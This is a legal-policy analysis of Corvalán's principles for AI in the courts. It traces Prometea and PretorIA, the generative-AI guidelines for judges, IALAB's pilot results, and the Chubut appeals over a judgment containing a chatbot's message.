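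The trial ran from November 2018 to January 2019. Prometea processed 2,016 decisions in under two minutes and suggested 32 urgent health cases, a task that the laboratory estimated would take a person 96 working days. The court was not using the system when Corvalán wrote in 2020 that the time spent selecting urgent cases there "was reduced" from 96 days to two minutes. Derechos Digitales describes the trial as a short proof of concept and criticises publicity that made the project look far more advanced than it was. The project's technical leader was more careful, calling it a pilot limited to health cases (quoted in De León Vargas, 2020, *La inteligencia artificial como instrumento salvador en la descongestión de los despachos*).

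The court drew mixed lessons from the trial. It reported problems with its data quality and with reading natural language, unresolved questions about who owned the code, and variables that might bias the machine learning. It then considered alternatives. A group of sponsors received five proposals, including ones from MIT and New York University, and chose Corvalán's laboratory to build a new system. The court presented the system as PretorIA in July 2020 and planned to start using it in 2021.

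PretorIA is closer to a pure white box than Prometea. As Derechos Digitales described it in December 2020, PretorIA used rules written by lawyers and programmers, without machine learning, and made no predictions. The rules specified which combinations of expressions indicate that a decision belongs to a category such as health. PretorIA labeled decisions with these categories and let staff search and count the results, but people still chose the cases.

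The checks on PretorIA also came closer to what Corvalán recommends. The court hired its own team of four specialists, who reviewed the laboratory's source code and ran further tests. Staff labelled about 2,500 decisions by hand to compare with PretorIA's labels, and planned to repeat the exercise regularly. The public could not inspect the code, however. The court promised to publish it but said in 2020 that the supplier had not yet delivered it.

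The evidence does not show that Corvalán's principles led the court to give up prediction. Derechos Digitales attributes the new design to the court's needs and guidelines, and does not name explainability as the reason for the change. The court's worry about biased variables may have played a part. Corvalán's main legal argument also has less force here, because Colombian law lets the justices choose which tutelas to review at their discretion and without giving reasons. Derechos Digitales still favours openness about PretorIA, partly because the categories give the public some insight into the court's legal thinking.

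The laboratory blurred the difference between the two systems. After the launch, it still credited PretorIA in its publicity with supervised machine learning and prediction, and with the 32 cases from the earlier trial. As late as 2026, Universidad del Rosario wrote that PretorIA selects cases according to the judge's criteria. That conflicts with the 2020 design, unless the court has changed the system since. The two descriptions imply different safeguards, because an error in labeling a decision makes a file harder to find, while an error in selection may mean that no justice ever considers the case.

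### Whether Prometea is still in use

The prosecutor's office was probably still using Prometea in 2025. The Blavatnik School's survey, which covers developments up to August of that year, describes it as a current tool and quotes an Argentine lawyer who says prosecutors use it mainly for traffic violations and basic legal opinions. This is a narrower role than Corvalán's paper might suggest.

Prometea's status in late 2026 is less certain, as the office has been investing in other AI. In the introduction to the office's *Memoria Institucional 2024* (2025), the chief prosecutor highlights a virtual assistant that helps people file criminal complaints. In June 2026, under its *Disposición OAF 32/2026* (2026), the office invited bids for a new platform to supply AI models, with a budget of 180 million pesos, starting with a chatbot to sort complaints and guide the public. The platform could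 run alongside Prometea or eventually replace it, but the invitation alone does not show that the office has retired Prometea.

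## How much human control does he demand, and is it enough for generative AI?

Corvalán wants people to supervise any AI that affects rights, but in setting out his principles he does not settle how much supervision is enough. This matters much more for large language models, the generative AI behind ChatGPT, than it did for Prometea. People can inspect Prometea's rules and keywords before anyone uses it, but nobody can trace how a large language model arrives at an answer. His laboratory's guidelines for these models rely mainly on a person checking the text the models produce.

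### Human oversight before ChatGPT

At the end of his 2018 article, Corvalán asks how much human intervention an AI system's result needs to be legitimate and to respect people's rights. He leaves the question for future work.

Corvalán is firmer in the summary of his presentation to the Organization of American States, where he calls for "mandatory and adequate human supervision of the process and of the decisions". He does not define "adequate", but supervising the "process" requires more than reading the finished document.

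The 2020 paper seems inconsistent on human control. Corvalán writes that AI systems cannot replace the jurisdiction of institutions, meaning their legal power to decide, but he also describes a "full automation" mode in which Prometea generates a document without any human intervention.

These statements are compatible if generating a document is different from deciding a case. When a program follows fixed rules, a person can supervise it by checking the rules and the template in advance, instead of stepping in every time. That is reasonable for routine notices, such as the more than 100 that Prometea can produce for the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in under two minutes. It is riskier for a housing benefit refusal, because the applicant's file may contain an error even when the rules are right.

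However, Corvalán leaves some doubt about how much human control he requires. He says that people check Prometea's predictions, but he does not say that someone reads every fully automated document. He also writes that systems deciding on their own "at least" cannot be the rule, which allows for exceptions he does not describe.

### The 2023 guidelines

Corvalán responded quickly to ChatGPT. In March 2023 his laboratory published a book comparing it with GPT-4, and in June he asked in an article for *La Ley* whether generative AI was a new renaissance. Later that year, Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues gave the courts detailed advice in *Guía de directrices para el uso de ChatGPT e IA generativa*. They propose "controlled and strictly supervised experimentation" and write that large language models make the black-box problem worse.

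They give two reasons. The companies do not reveal which data they used to train the models or how they adjust the answers. The models are also neural networks, which makes it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to explain a decision in the detail the law requires.

Read strictly, Corvalán's 2018 rules against closed code and untraceable methods would keep ChatGPT out of any case that affects fundamental rights. In the guide, he and his colleagues start from the same problem but are less strict. They would let courts use these models as assistants, but not delegate decisions to them.

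Corvalán did not excuse COMPAS on the ground that it only advised judges, so it is hard to defend the change by saying that an assistant does not affect anyone's rights because the judge still decides. The guide's suggested uses for the assistant include drafting judgments, weighing legal principles and assessing evidence. In one sample prompt, a judge must decide whether a worker lost her job through her own conduct or because she was pregnant. The judge gives the model the facts and the evidence and asks for help in evaluating them. Equality was on Corvalán's 2018 list of protected rights, and Corvalán and colleagues do not explain why the earlier prohibition would not apply.

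Their main safeguards are these:

- People control the system before and after use, and never delegate a decision to it.
- Staff treat every generated court document as a draft. Someone who knows the subject edits it and checks it against the law and the facts of the case.
- Staff do not enter sensitive personal data, and learn to anonymise documents.
- Reviewers look for false information, doubtful sources and stereotypes.
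- Each court specifies which documents staff may draft with AI and which prompts they may use, trains its staff and monitors the results.

Some of the advice is hard to reconcile with the warnings. Corvalán and colleagues caution that language models fail fairly often at logical reasoning, yet they supply a prompt for ChatGPT to assess the logical coherence of three witnesses' testimony. A short version of the guide, *Directrices de uso de la IA generativa de texto y ChatGPT* (Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues, 2024), tells courts not to use generative AI as a search engine but lists searching for case law among its possible uses.

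The short version also leaves out black boxes. It lists false answers, bias, weak logic and sensitivity to the wording of a prompt as limitations. The full guide gave opacity as a separate reason for treating the output as a draft. This omission will matter more as models improve, because it can still be impossible to trace how a model that rarely makes mistakes reached its answer.

### What the laboratory measured

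In May 2024 IALAB published a study of how generative AI affects work in several sectors, including the courts. For the judicial part, IALAB worked with the federal board of Argentina's provincial high courts (JUFEJUS) on 29 tests, carried out by teams of judges and officials from six provinces and the City of Buenos Aires. UBA IALAB's *Resultados Preliminares del Programa Piloto de Uso Estratégico y Responsable de IA* summarises the results. Across the study, generative AI achieved an "efficiency" of 77 per cent on highly complex tasks, 38 per cent on moderately complex ones and 28 per cent on simple ones. In one test, identifying the grounds of a constitutional appeal took two and a half minutes instead of 25.

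The example measures time saved but not accuracy. The largest time savings also came on the most complex tasks, where a reviewer is likely to need the most time to find a mistake. Someone would have to read the appeal to be sure the model had not missed a ground of appeal, and that reading is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

A larger pilot followed, with results published in 2025. It was national, and its organisers included the Mendoza judiciary's innovation laboratory, IALAB, JUFEJUS and several universities. Volunteers ranging from administrative staff to judges used chatbots for court work and recorded what they did in spreadsheets. The organisers collected 2,845 interactions from 1,007 spreadsheets. The volunteers rated each result from 1 to 5 for time saved and for quality.

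| Tool | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.30 | 3.78 |
| Copilot | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Gemini | 3.97 | 3.33 |
| Others | 4.02 | 3.79 |

UBA IALAB describes the ratings as highly positive, though they were higher for speed than for quality, where no tool reached 4. The ratings are the users' own impressions, and the laboratory does not report how many answers contained errors or how many of those errors the volunteers caught. The volunteers reported invented information and misread legal documents, and stressed that someone had to check the answers. The models they used, such as GPT-4o and the first version of Gemini, are well out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to the tools courts could use in late 2026.

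The pilot is more informative about how court staff use chatbots. Drafting made up 31 per cent of use, analysing information 17 per cent and searching for it 12 per cent. At the appeal stage, 43 per cent of use was for drafting judgments, so people were using these tools close to the decision. They mostly used free or personal accounts that their courts did not manage.

UBA IALAB distinguishes between individual accounts and systems that a court's technical staff run centrally. It recommends audits and standards of transparency and traceability for central systems, and prioritizes training and awareness of risks for individual use. It still wants "algorithmic transparency" in every case, but does not explain how a commercial language model could provide it.

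The laboratory also suggests that rules requiring staff to get authorisation for using AI or disclose its use could become obsolete, since programs such as Microsoft Word now have AI built in. It prefers rules that depend on the stakes, with strong safeguards for criminal judgments and lighter ones for standardised procedures. Even in criminal cases, it envisages AI suggesting arguments based on precedent, provided that a person plays the decisive part. Neither the guide nor the pilot report reconciles this with Corvalán's 2018 view that courts could not yet use AI to help decide parole.

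### A chatbot's message in a criminal judgment

Argentine courts have drawn on the 2023 guide in their own rules. The Poder Judicial de Río Negro names it as one of the bases of its *Protocolo de Buenas Prácticas*, along with guidance for judges in the United Kingdom. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, that province's highest court, also cites the guide. Its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) require trained professionals to review all AI output before it enters a case, and forbid judges to delegate decisions.

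Two months after the court adopted these rules, a judge in the Chubut town of Esquel convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The defence had challenged the two main pieces of evidence, security camera footage and an expert's comparison of it with the defendant and his car. The judge rejected both challenges in part IV of the judgment, just below a sentence that reads, translated from Spanish, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

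The defence did not raise the matter on appeal, but the appeal judges found the sentence themselves. In October 2025, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial. Judge Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, concluded that human review had been absent or deficient, since a careful reader would have noticed the message. The trial judge had not recorded what he asked the chatbot to do, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. Estefanía thought he had probably delegated the decision. She also cited an opinion of the Ibero-American Commission on Judicial Ethics that recommends "white box" algorithms for the courts and advises against black boxes.

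In March 2026, five months after the annulment, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The justices held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge states, not the tools the judge used to reach them. A judge's deliberations are secret, and the law does not require a record of what went into them. The court's AI rules bind judges, but breaking them does not invalidate a judgment unless the breach substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The justices found neither here. They sent the case back to a new panel to decide the defence's original grounds of appeal, so they did not decide whether the evidence justified the conviction.

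A criminal appeals court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, took a similar approach to a lawyer's use of AI. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reports that the lawyer had used generative AI to write an appeal and left fragments of the exchange with it in the file. In August 2026 the court decided that using AI was not in itself a ground for nullity, and that the consequences depended on the arguments and on whether anyone had suffered harm.

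### Whether checking the draft is enough

The safeguard has moved from explaining the system to checking its output, which is sensible for many tasks. A reader can compare a plain-language version of a ruling with the original, or look up every precedent in a draft, without knowing anything about neural networks. The Esquel judges describe a case in which an appeals court in Rosario caught a lawyer citing nonexistent precedents, including one he had attributed to that same court. Estefanía also found a flaw in the robbery judgment just by reading it. The judge appeared to have weighed the evidence before deciding whether it was valid.

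The Chubut justices' reasoning also fits the purpose of the duty to give reasons, since bad grounds fail on appeal whether a judge, a clerk or a chatbot wrote them.

But a review of the draft can miss errors that don't show in the text. If the model overlooks a witness who supports the defendant, the draft may still read well. Bias can be just as hard to see. In the case of the pregnant worker, a competent writer could give respectable reasons for either outcome. A judge who reads only one version can check whether its reasons hold up, but not whether the model would have favoured the employer less if the worker had been a man. To find that out, someone would have to run many similar cases through the model, changing one detail at a time. Corvalán and colleagues recommend monitoring performance through feedback from users, but users see one case at a time and would probably not notice such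 a pattern.

Reviewers may also trust a draft too much. Corvalán and colleagues recognise this danger, noting that language models imitate a confident, expert style even when they are wrong. The Esquel judgment shows that a judge can sign generated text without reading it closely, but one case cannot show how common this is. Páez cites studies of deference to algorithms which suggest that the problem is wider. Reviewers may well defer more to a finished draft than to a bare recommendation, because the draft supplies reasons as well as a result.

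Checking the output is therefore a reasonable safeguard when the reviewer can compare the draft with something independent, such as a statute, a cited case or a short source text. It is much weaker when the model helps weigh evidence or choose the outcome. Judges could reduce the risk by reaching a provisional view before consulting the model, but in the sample prompt about the dismissed worker, the judge asks for help first.

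This safeguard is also hard for outsiders to monitor. The Chubut directives do not expressly require judges to disclose AI use. Estefanía derived this duty from the principles of transparency and supervision, but the province's highest court ruled that judges need not document their tools. She acknowledged that without the stray sentence, her court would never have discovered that the judge had used a chatbot.
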